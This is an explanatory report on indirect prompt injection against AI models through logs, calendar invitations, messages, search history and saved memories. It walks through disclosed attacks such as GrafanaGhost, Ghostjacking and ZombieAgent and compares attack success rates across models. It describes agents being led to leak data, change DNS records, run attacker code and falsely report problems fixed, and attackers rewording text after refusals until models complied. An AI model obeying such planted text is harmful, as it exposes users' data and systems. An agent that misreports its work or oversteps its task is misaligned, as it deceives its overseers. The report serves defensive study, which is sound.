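Normally the visitor's browser fills in the address and its own name. But anyone can send a request from a short program instead and put a paragraph of English where the browser's name should be. The server records what it receives without checking that such a browser exists, because a log that left out strange requests would be useless for investigating them.

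### How outsiders write into logs

Attackers can get text into logs through usernames and error messages as well as web requests. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists attempted usernames among the fields an attacker controls. A login page that records failed attempts will record whatever a stranger typed into the username box. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that when a program fails on something a user entered, it typically copies the input into the error message so that engineers can see what caused the fault.

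Even a failed request can put an attacker's text in a log. A firewall that blocks a suspicious request before it reaches the website usually still records it.

Some companies also collect error reports from their visitors' browsers, through services such as Datadog and Sentry. The browser needs a key to send a report, so the web page contains the key and anyone can copy it. The security start-up Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. Someone with one of these keys can write a whole false error report, not just one field of a log line.

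### What models do with logs

A busy server can write thousands of log lines an hour, in a format that is tedious to read. An engineer can ask an assistant what a line means, or have it search the logs to find out why the website works for some customers and not others. At the software firm, the assistant might find that every failed export involved a customer with more than a year of invoices.

Security teams use models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and suggest responses. Cloudflare (2026) describes a service in which several specialised agents analyse security alerts. Ordinary software collects the evidence, the models interpret it, and human analysts receive the recommendations. Other agents repair faults themselves by running commands on the company's cloud account.

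*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Salesforce researcher Seymour at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, notes that attackers write a large part of the logs that security agents read. A security team can't ask its assistant to ignore text from strangers, because investigating an attack requires reading what the attacker sent.

### Passwords and keys in logs

Logs hold private data that nobody decided to put there. The invented log line contains a customer number and an employee's email address because the web address of the invoice export page includes them. If Dana types her password into the username box by mistake, the log may record it when the login fails. An error message that repeats a program's settings can include the key the program uses to open a database.

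Large technology companies have logged passwords by mistake. In May 2018, Twitter advised its more than 330 million users to consider changing their passwords after a bug wrote the passwords to an internal log in readable form. In March 2019, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that Facebook's internal applications had logged the readable passwords of between 200 million and 600 million users, and that more than 20,000 employees could search them. Both companies said they had found no sign of misuse. Neither case involved a language model, but an assistant searching such a log for errors could also have found passwords.

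These leaks are easy to miss because the software appears to work normally, so a company that has never searched its logs for passwords and keys can't assume there are none. If outsiders can also write to the same log, it both holds private data and gives an attacker a place to put instructions for the model. The attacker then needs only a way to send the data out.

### Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist is an assistant for people who run systems on Google's cloud service. The security firm Tenable noticed that it read the raw text of log entries when it explained them, and tested what would happen if an outsider had written some of that text. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes the test:

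1. The attacker sends a web request to a small program that the victim runs on Google's cloud, with planted text in place of the browser's name. The attacker doesn't need to sign in.
2. Google's logging service records the request, including the planted text.
3. The victim, an engineer looking through the logs, asks Gemini to explain the entry.
4. Gemini reads the entry, follows the planted text and includes a link to a phishing page in its summary.

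The engineer would have had little reason to doubt the link, because it appeared in Google's own tool. Gemini's display shortened the details of what it had read, so the planted text stayed hidden unless the engineer expanded the details. The engineer could trigger the attack by clicking the button that explains a log entry, or by asking a general question that made Gemini search the logs, such as one about the latest activity.

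Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link, but it said a more serious attack "should be possible". Gemini could look up a company's cloud resources through another Google service, so planted text might tell it to list the publicly reachable ones, or to search for badly set permissions, and put the results in a link. If the engineer clicked the link, the results would go to the attacker, who could use them to plan a break-in. Tenable doesn't say whether Gemini made such queries with the engineer's own permissions or separate ones, which would determine how much an attacker could learn.

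Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium severity. Tenable reported it to Google on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later and said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. Log summaries now show links as plain text with the full address visible, instead of as clickable links. Tenable later published the flaw with two others in Gemini, one involving search history and the other web browsing. Tenable reports no real victims.

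The repair addresses the attack Tenable demonstrated, because an engineer who can see a strange address is less likely to visit it. It also blocks the route Tenable proposed for stealing data, unless somebody copies the address into a browser. Strangers can still plant the text, as they still could after Salesforce's repairs to Agentforce.

### GrafanaGhost

Grafana is widely used software that gathers measurements and logs from a company's systems and displays them as charts. It may show sales figures and customer records as well as the health of servers, and it has an AI assistant that answers questions about this data. In April 2026, Noma Security, the firm that found ForcedLeak in Salesforce, disclosed a flaw in the assistant and named it GrafanaGhost.

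CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* gives Noma's account of the attack. An outsider without a login sends a specially made request that leaves text where the assistant will read it. The text makes the assistant try to display an image from the attacker's server, with company data in the image's address. Grafana's check for blocking images from outside addresses failed. The model refused the researchers' early attempts, so they changed the text until it complied.

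Grafana Labs, which makes the software, thanked Noma for the report and fixed the image check, but rejected most of Noma's other claims. Its security chief, Joe McManus, told Hackread that there was no reasonable way to exploit the flaw (*GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*). Noma has since responded to him, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev.

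| Point in dispute | Noma | Grafana Labs |
|---|---|---|
| What the user had to do | Fewer than two steps, as part of normal work with logs | Repeatedly tell the assistant to follow the instructions in the logs |
| Whether the user got a warning | No | Yes, the assistant pointed out the malicious instructions |
| Whether the attack could run in the background | Yes | No |

If opening or asking about a log entry was enough to trigger the attack, GrafanaGhost was zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak, because reading logs is what Grafana is for. If the user had to overrule a warning several times, hardly anyone would fall for it. Noma published a video of the attack, but the press accounts don't include a success rate or the user's exact questions, either of which would help settle how much the user had to do. Both companies have a stake in the answer, since Noma sells protection against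 such attacks and Grafana sells the product.

Bradley Smith, deputy security chief at the security firm BeyondTrust, said in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* that the danger depends heavily on how a company sets up Grafana, including whether its AI features are on and whether the network limits outgoing requests. His view is probably the safest reading of the evidence, because the image flaw was real and a company that blocked requests to unknown servers would have been protected whichever account of the clicks is right.

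McManus said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud, the version Grafana Labs hosts. Many organisations run Grafana on their own servers, where Grafana Labs would find it harder to tell whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Agents that repair what they read about

The Gemini and Grafana assistants could display something harmful, but an agent with permission to change systems can do damage directly. In August 2026, Tenet demonstrated an attack called Ghostjacking on agents connected through MCP to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

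In the Cloudflare test, the attacker sends a request containing planted text that the company's firewall is certain to block. The firewall logs the request, and an engineer later asks a coding agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the planted text for a real security finding and tries to fix the problem by changing the company's DNS records, which can send the company's web traffic and email to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent reported the problem as resolved.

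Receiving a company's incoming email, including password reset links, is worth more to a data thief than stealing one document, because the thief can keep collecting messages until somebody notices.

The Datadog attack used one of the exposed keys to plant a false alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check for errors, it ran the attacker's program, which stole cloud credentials. In the Sentry attack, the false report went first to Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding, and a second agent trusted it and ran the code. An engineer who checked the source of the advice would have seen Seer, a tool their company had chosen.

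Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, and these were its own tests. It found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable, but the press accounts don't name any company that had data stolen this way. Tenet says the platforms acknowledge that they can't fix the problem at their end. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Sentry responded to an earlier report by blocking the specific text that Tenet had used in its test. A filter like that stops few attacks other than copies of the test.

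### How often a log entry can take over an agent

In April 2026, Shah tested eight models as agents for finding faults in cloud systems. He put 32 planted instructions into log entries, error reports and similar records, and gave each agent tools to read them and run commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. He tested each model on every instruction five times, and the table shows how often it issued exactly the command the attacker wanted.

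| Model | Told it could investigate and fix problems | Told to report and not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the agents were told not to fix anything, every model except Llama ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, while Llama still ran it in almost a third. This precaution is easy to take, but it depends on the model obeying its user over the log.

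Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the attacker's command, but it ran some other risky command in 19.4% of trials with planted text. It ran no risky commands when the logs contained no planted text, so the attacks did influence it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran risky commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on logs with planted text (15.6%), which suggests that it was too quick to attempt repairs.

Sonnet's score of zero also contrasts with Tenet's claim that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten on Claude Code running the same model. Shah used fixed instructions that he had written in advance, while Tenet says it had an AI agent reword its attack after every refusal until it worked. That difference probably explains much of the gap, although the two tests also used different tools and tasks, and the press accounts don't give Tenet's number of trials.

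Separate filters did little in Shah's test. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 instructions and Google's detected none, although both caught the same text when he submitted it outside a log. A company that tests a filter on bare sentences could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on logs. Google told Shah that its reward programme for reported flaws did not cover such failures.

Planted text can also do harm when the model has no tools. Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o mini to classify and summarise simulated records of attacks, some of which contained text meant to make the attack look harmless. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. But the most effective kind of planted text worked on 96% of unprotected summaries, and the three defences they tried reduced this to between 27% and 75%. The manipulated summaries usually left the attack out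 or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright. A hurried analyst would be less likely to question such omissions and understatements.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, on artificial logs, and much stronger models have come out since. Their result still suggests how planted text can help with an ordinary theft. Someone copying customer records with a stolen password would gain time if the security team's daily summary left out the copying.

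### Why companies overlook logs

A company deciding what to connect to an assistant will probably recognise that strangers can write to its mailbox and support form. It may miss the same risk in its logs, because its own servers write them, only its staff read them, and nobody addresses messages to them.

Strangers can plant text in logs more easily than in almost any other source. An email attack needs an address and a lead form attack needs a form, but almost every service open to the internet records its visitors. Tenable lists ten Google Cloud services that an outsider could use to plant text, and notes that attackers could send it to all of them at once without choosing a victim. Attackers could also send a request that causes an error, which gives an engineer a reason to read the log sooner.

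That engineer often has far wider access than the account manager in the first example. People who investigate faults may need to inspect databases, change settings and restart services, and an assistant that works with their permissions can do the same. Text planted in a log may therefore reach somebody who runs the whole system.

Before logs reach a model, software can remove passwords and keys, which also protects the company from conventional theft. It can also replace the browser's name with a short label from a fixed list, such as "Firefox on Windows" or "unknown", so that an attacker can't put instructions there. The web address is harder to clean up, because the engineer needs it to find the fault. Pandey and Bhujang suggest keeping each field marked with its origin throughout the tool, so that people can see which words came from outside.

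To answer most questions about a fault, an assistant needs only the logs and perhaps the program's code. Shah recommends giving agents only the tools they need for the job and having a person approve any change. To find out why Dana's invoices failed, the assistant doesn't need to edit the firm's DNS records or use the web. Without web access, it would be much harder for the assistant to send out a password it found in the log.

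## Calendars, message histories and saved memories

Before calling Harlow Freight about the renewal, the account manager might ask the Gemini app on their phone whether Thursday afternoon is free. Consumer assistants answer such questions by reading personal records. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) reports that Gemini can read a person's mail, photos, search history and YouTube activity if given permission. These records mix work with private life, so one calendar may list a pricing meeting, a job interview at a competitor and a hospital appointment.

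| Source | What the assistant uses it for | Who else can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Finding free time, arranging meetings | Anyone who sends an invitation, depending on the settings |
| Private messages | Summarising chats, reading messages aloud, replying | Anyone with the user's number or account name |
| Search history | Fitting answers to the user's interests | In one test, a website the user visited |
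| Location | Local answers, such as nearby restaurants | Normally nobody, because the device supplies it |
| Saved memories | Remembering the user between conversations | The writer of anything the assistant has read |

### Calendar invitations

Google Calendar often adds an invitation to the recipient's schedule as soon as it arrives. Users can choose to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding to the invitation email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, think most people keep the default. They add that Google warns users that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. That option also still adds invitations from known people who may be hostile, such as a jealous partner or a former colleague.

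The researchers tested attacks through meeting invitations on Gemini on the web, in its phone app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker knew the victim's email address and planted text in the meeting's title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the context window. The victim then replied to Gemini's answer. Google had tried to stop one of Gemini's tools from triggering another, but this protection failed.

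In one test, Gemini opened a page on an outside server, and the page's address contained the titles of six of the user's meetings. In another, which began with an email, the address contained the subject line of a message in the user's inbox. The researchers also made a phone join their Zoom call with its camera on, and opened the windows in a home with connected appliances. They could find a phone's rough location just by making it open their web page, because the request revealed its IP address.

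Nassi and colleagues list 14 possible outcomes and rate ten of them as high risk or worse. They call nearly all the attacks "very likely", but they base this rating on how little equipment, skill and time an attacker needs and how little the victim has to do, not on how often attempts succeed.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted text. In a statement, it called the techniques "theoretical", although they had worked on its live products.

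Another invitation attack followed in January 2026. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Miggo planted text in an event's description. When the user asked whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini summarised a day's private meetings, created a new event with the summary in its description, and then told the user that the time was free.

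The attacker could get the data only if they could see the new event. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* quotes Miggo as saying that many company calendar setups allowed this. Like a reply to a support ticket, the event carried the data out without a suspicious web address. Google has since added protections against the attack. Neither account mentions a real victim.

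Captain recommends the strictest calendar setting, which keeps an invitation off the calendar until the user responds to it. Flight bookings and tickets would then stop appearing automatically. The setting also leaves the invitation email in the inbox, where an assistant connected to Gmail could still read it.

### Private messages

People connect message histories to an assistant to catch up on long chats or find an address a friend sent months ago. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, connected an agent to WhatsApp through an MCP server that could read and send messages.

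Its first test added a second MCP server, which the attacker controlled. This server offered a harmless-looking tool that supplied a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server added planted text to the tool's description without notifying the user. The agent reads the descriptions of all its connected tools, so the text affected how it used WhatsApp without it having to use the fact tool. The next message it sent went to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached.

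In the second test, the attacker needed only the victim's WhatsApp number. A single message containing planted text made the agent send out the phone numbers of the victim's recent contacts when it next looked through the chats. This was harder to achieve than the first attack. Invariant Labs suggests the reason may be that models give less weight to text a tool returns than to the tool's description.

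The agent asked the user to confirm each outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar number and only the beginning of the text. A user who had just asked the agent to send a short greeting could easily have approved it. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect the messages, because the agent read them with the user's own access. The post describes tests rather than real thefts, and it includes no reply from WhatsApp and reports no fix. A change to WhatsApp alone might not have been enough, since the first attack came through a different connector.

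An assistant may also read messages without a connector to the messaging app. On Android phones, Gemini can read out notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Slack. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair, one of the researchers behind the calendar study, exploited this feature. A stranger's message made Gemini announce a fake message as if it came from one of the victim's real contacts, and the attacker didn't need to know the contact's name. Someone who is driving would have trouble checking the announcement against the screen.

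Yair also made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. The earlier calendar attacks had done neither. Google required the user's agreement for both, but the user gave it believing they were answering a different question. The daily task could give an attacker a new chance each evening, because it would read whatever strangers had sent since it last ran.

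SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real users.

### Search history and location

Tenable, which also found the flaw in Gemini's log assistant, showed in September 2025 that a website could plant instructions for Gemini in a visitor's search history. Gemini had a feature that used a person's past searches to tailor its answers. In Tenable's test, code on the attacker's website added searches containing the instructions when the victim visited. When the victim later used Gemini, it read those searches and followed the instructions. Its answer included a link containing the victim's saved information and location, and clicking the link would send that data to the attacker.

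Tenable's other consumer finding was that Gemini's browsing tool could send a user's saved information to an attacker. Google had already restricted the images and links in Gemini's answers, but Gemini could still fetch web pages. Gemini refused a plain request to send out saved information this way, but a later version of the request worked. Gemini requested a page on Tenable's server with the mock victim's saved information in the address, and the server recorded it. The user didn't need to click anything.

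The browsing flaw still needed an entry point, such as a web page or the search history. Combining the two flaws might therefore have let an attacker carry out the first attack without a click.

| Flaw | Google's fix |
|---|---|
| Planted text in search history | Withdrew the vulnerable model and continued to strengthen the personalisation feature |
| Personal data sent out through the browsing tool | Stopped planted text from sending data out through browsing |

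Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* confirms that Google fixed both. Tenable doesn't say whether a website can still add searches to a visitor's history. If it can, any other assistant that reads the history would be exposed to the same planted text.

### Saved memories

A new conversation normally starts without the text of the last one. Many assistants save short notes about the user, such as a preference for brief answers or the name of a regular customer, to avoid asking the same things again. Radware reports that ChatGPT's memory feature is on unless the user turns it off.

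Planted text usually stops affecting the assistant when the conversation ends, unless the assistant reads the source again. But if the assistant saves the text as a memory, it can affect later conversations, even after the user has deleted the original file. The memory appears as a note about the user, so nothing obvious shows the assistant or the user that it came from a stranger.

The ZombieAgent attacks on ChatGPT, which began with emails and shared files, also planted instructions in its saved memories. In one test, the user gave ChatGPT a file once, and text in the file made it save two rules. The first was to read and follow an email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered, even in new chats. Radware also altered a stored medical history,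 which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connector. But a chat could still read its memories first and use a connector afterwards, so the saved rules could be used to reach the user's mailbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025 and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware doesn't say whether the fix removed rules that a model had already saved.

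The attack would still have worked if the user had connected Gmail a month after ChatGPT read the file. A review of the new connector would have found nothing wrong, because the planted rule was already in the assistant's memory.

### How often assistants save planted text

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model saves a false memory, whether a later conversation retrieves it, and whether the model acts on it. They paired ordinary documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences or beliefs, and 200 were about actions, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. An automated process improved the planted text until it worked across many documents.

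The table gives results for assistants that write their own memories. The last column covers action memories that the assistant had already retrieved in a later conversation, during tasks on a related subject.

| Model | Saved false preferences or beliefs | Saved false memories about actions | Acted on a retrieved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
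| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about actions, but it acted on most of those that the researchers put in its memory store, so its protection came mainly from not saving them. When the later task was unrelated to the memory, the six models acted on it in only 6% to 17% of cases. An attacker who wants a file uploaded therefore does best with a memory about uploading files, which is also the kind that looks most like a real preference.

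These figures overstate the risk of data theft because memories meant to cause theft were among the harder ones to plant, and an attack has to succeed at every step. With the steps combined, between 3% and 66% of attacks using action memories succeeded on related tasks, depending on the model.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The attacks therefore work outside a test program, but 24 of 25 isn't a general success rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

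Instructions to ignore such text gave uneven protection. After a simple warning not to form memories from outside content, GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false preferences. A more carefully developed warning cut this to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% once the attacker adapted. With the same warning, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% at first and 64.6% after the attacker adapted, while Claude and Gemini saved none in either case.

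Other work suggests that the design of the memory store matters as well as the model. *MemoryDojo* (2026) followed planted text through a series of tasks and found that the attacks' success varied substantially between memory systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes an attack in which an email plants an entry in an agent's memory. The entry has no effect until the user discusses a subject such as health, tax or money in a later conversation. The agent then sends the user's personal information to the attacker. In some memory systems, the user cannot see the planted entry.

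### Controlling what the assistant remembers

Nassi and colleagues suggest that an assistant shouldn't update its saved information after using a tool that brings in outside data. It could still read the invitation or file but couldn't save anything from it. This would be somewhat less convenient for the user. For example, an assistant that had just read a flight confirmation couldn't save the seat preference in it, though the user could type the preference into a new chat.

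Asking the user to approve each memory is less restrictive, and *PerMIT* (2026) builds a confirmation step into the memory store. The notification attack on Gemini shows that such a step can fail if users don't know what they are agreeing to. The request should therefore show the exact text of the memory and its source, on a screen the model can't write to.

If a product shows its saved memories, users can review them and delete any they don't recognise. A good time to do this is before connecting a new mailbox or document store, since a rule saved months earlier could apply to the new data. If the product doesn't show its memories, clearing them all first is safer.

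## How often current models obey planted instructions

The firms that found flaws in Copilot, Agentforce and Gemini showed that planted text can make a product leak data, but most didn't report how often the attacks failed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a tester sends 200 emails containing planted text and the assistant leaks a pricing memo in six cases, the rate is 3%.

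How often a model obeys planted instructions depends heavily on the tester's choices. The email agents that Wu and colleagues tested resisted nearly all the standard attacks but obeyed most of those written specifically for email. The task matters too, because an agent that can send messages gives an attacker more possible goals than one that only writes summaries. An attacker with 15 tries will do better than one with a single try, and one who reads each refusal and rewrites the text will usually do better still.

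Testers also define success differently. In a public contest, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 contestants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and about 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would presumably have been higher if the agent hadn't had to hide the action.

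### Office tasks with planted text

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models, including several released in the autumn of 2026. PromptArmor added planted text, modelled on attacks its own researchers had found, to tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's public collection of professional work tasks. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend trades while the attacker uses the planted text to try to make it do something else. The rates cover more than data theft, because the attacker's goals also include tampering with systems and installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

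The table gives about half of the results as of November 2026. PromptArmor ran each test five times, with every model at its medium reasoning setting.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
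| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. That average excludes Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor added later. It also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how widely it is used, so it isn't the chance that a typical company's assistant will obey planted text.

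The margins of error are wide enough that the order near the top could change if PromptArmor repeated the test, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are too close to rank. The gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's and xAI's newer models did far better than their older ones, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so a company can't assume that an upgrade makes its assistant safer.

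PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, and it advertises its high success rates as an advantage over other tests, which it says rely on attacks that no longer work on leading models. Its figures are best read as estimates of what a skilled attacker might achieve with methods that have already worked elsewhere. Its choice of attacks matters less when comparing models, because they faced the same kind of test.

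### What the developers report

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%, so 0.21% of attacks succeeded. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

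The attacks in these tests came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra to resist injection. The very low figure may partly reflect Astra's training against the same kind of attack.

OpenAI also reports an outside test with 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. The attacks covered coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. With 15 tries per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has dropped an older test called Connectors because recent models nearly always passed it.

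Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a similar set of 1,130 Gray Swan attacks. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.2% for one try and 2.0% for 15. In a separate web browsing test, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic turned on safeguards that check what the model reads and review risky actions before they happen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the outside injection test.

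Google's models came first and second in FrontierBreach, but Google has published less about injection. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found no injection results in Google's safety documents for Gemini 3.

### Academic tests

In June 2026, Niu, Qu and colleagues, mostly university researchers, tested five models inside three working agent products, OpenClaw and two related ones (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*). OpenClaw runs continuously on its user's computer, with access to files, credentials and outside services. The researchers put unique fake credentials where the agent could find them, then checked whether any turned up in places such as its replies, outgoing messages, saved memories or logs.

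Across 406 tasks, between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the product. Some tasks used malicious add-ons or tampered with the agent's memory, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone. On products without extra protection, malicious plugins, which run with the agent's full permissions, succeeded every time, however well the model resisted planted text.

The surrounding software also made a large difference for some models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time in one product and 22% in another with more protection, though Niu and colleagues note that the safer product had also lost some features. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 22% of the time in all three products. Both models are older than the ones at the top of PromptArmor's table.

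An earlier study, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), measured only data theft. The researchers built an agent that could search a company's internal documents and read web pages. A user asked it to summarise a blog post that contained hidden text. An attack succeeded if a secret from the internal documents reached the researchers' server.

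Grok 4 revealed the secret in 72.4% of attempts, while several other models never did. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) revealed it 28.3% of the time and one with 32 billion did so 8.2% of the time. Rall and colleagues tried each version of the attack only once per model, and most of these models are now out of date. But a Grok model did worst in both this study and PromptArmor's, so Grok 4.5's 91.4% is less likely to be just a result of the particular attacks PromptArmor used.

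### Why the figures differ

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in five tests, with results from about 4% to 52%.

| Test | How the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks | Per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | |
| Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | At least one success in 15 tries | 20.0% | | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | At least one success in 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% | |
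| PromptArmor's office tasks | Average over repeated runs | 33.3% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| OpenAI's message board | Share of runs in which the model followed the planted text | 52% | 0% | |

The last row comes from a test in which an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board. Posts on the board urged it to do things such as disclose private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to bring out bad behaviour, which helps explain Sol's high figure.

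Claude Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. Gray Swan supplied both sets, but Sol scored 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other, so they were not equally hard. In PromptArmor's test, the margins of error for Astra and Opus 5 overlap.

How often an attack succeeds can depend more on the attacker's skill than on the model. When OpenAI compared the GPT-Red program with human testers on the same scenarios, the program broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while the human testers did so in 13%. If a company hires a few testers for a week and they mostly fail, that result reflects the testers' skill as well as the assistant's resistance to attack.

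A test that uses thousands of attacks can still be narrow if most of them repeat the same few tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Sweden on two programs that generate attacks. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller one failed 11. The researchers think the programs had mostly reworded a few tricks. A supplier that says its assistant withstood thousands of attacks should be able to say how many different methods those attacks used.

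Results also vary by task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding test without any safeguards. When the same model controlled a computer screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The best figure in a system card may therefore come from a task very different from reading email.

### What happens after 50 tries

An attacker who fails once can send another email. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, n tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

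1 − (1 − p)^n

A single attempt against Gemini 4 Carbon succeeds 2.4% of the time, so the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.976^50, or about 30%. The attacker would therefore have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be more than 99% at Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 10.0%, and nearly 10% at a rate of 0.2%.

A low success rate for one attempt is therefore less reassuring than it looks. But the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts, as Anthropic's own measurements show.

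| Model and task | One try | Measured after more tries | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

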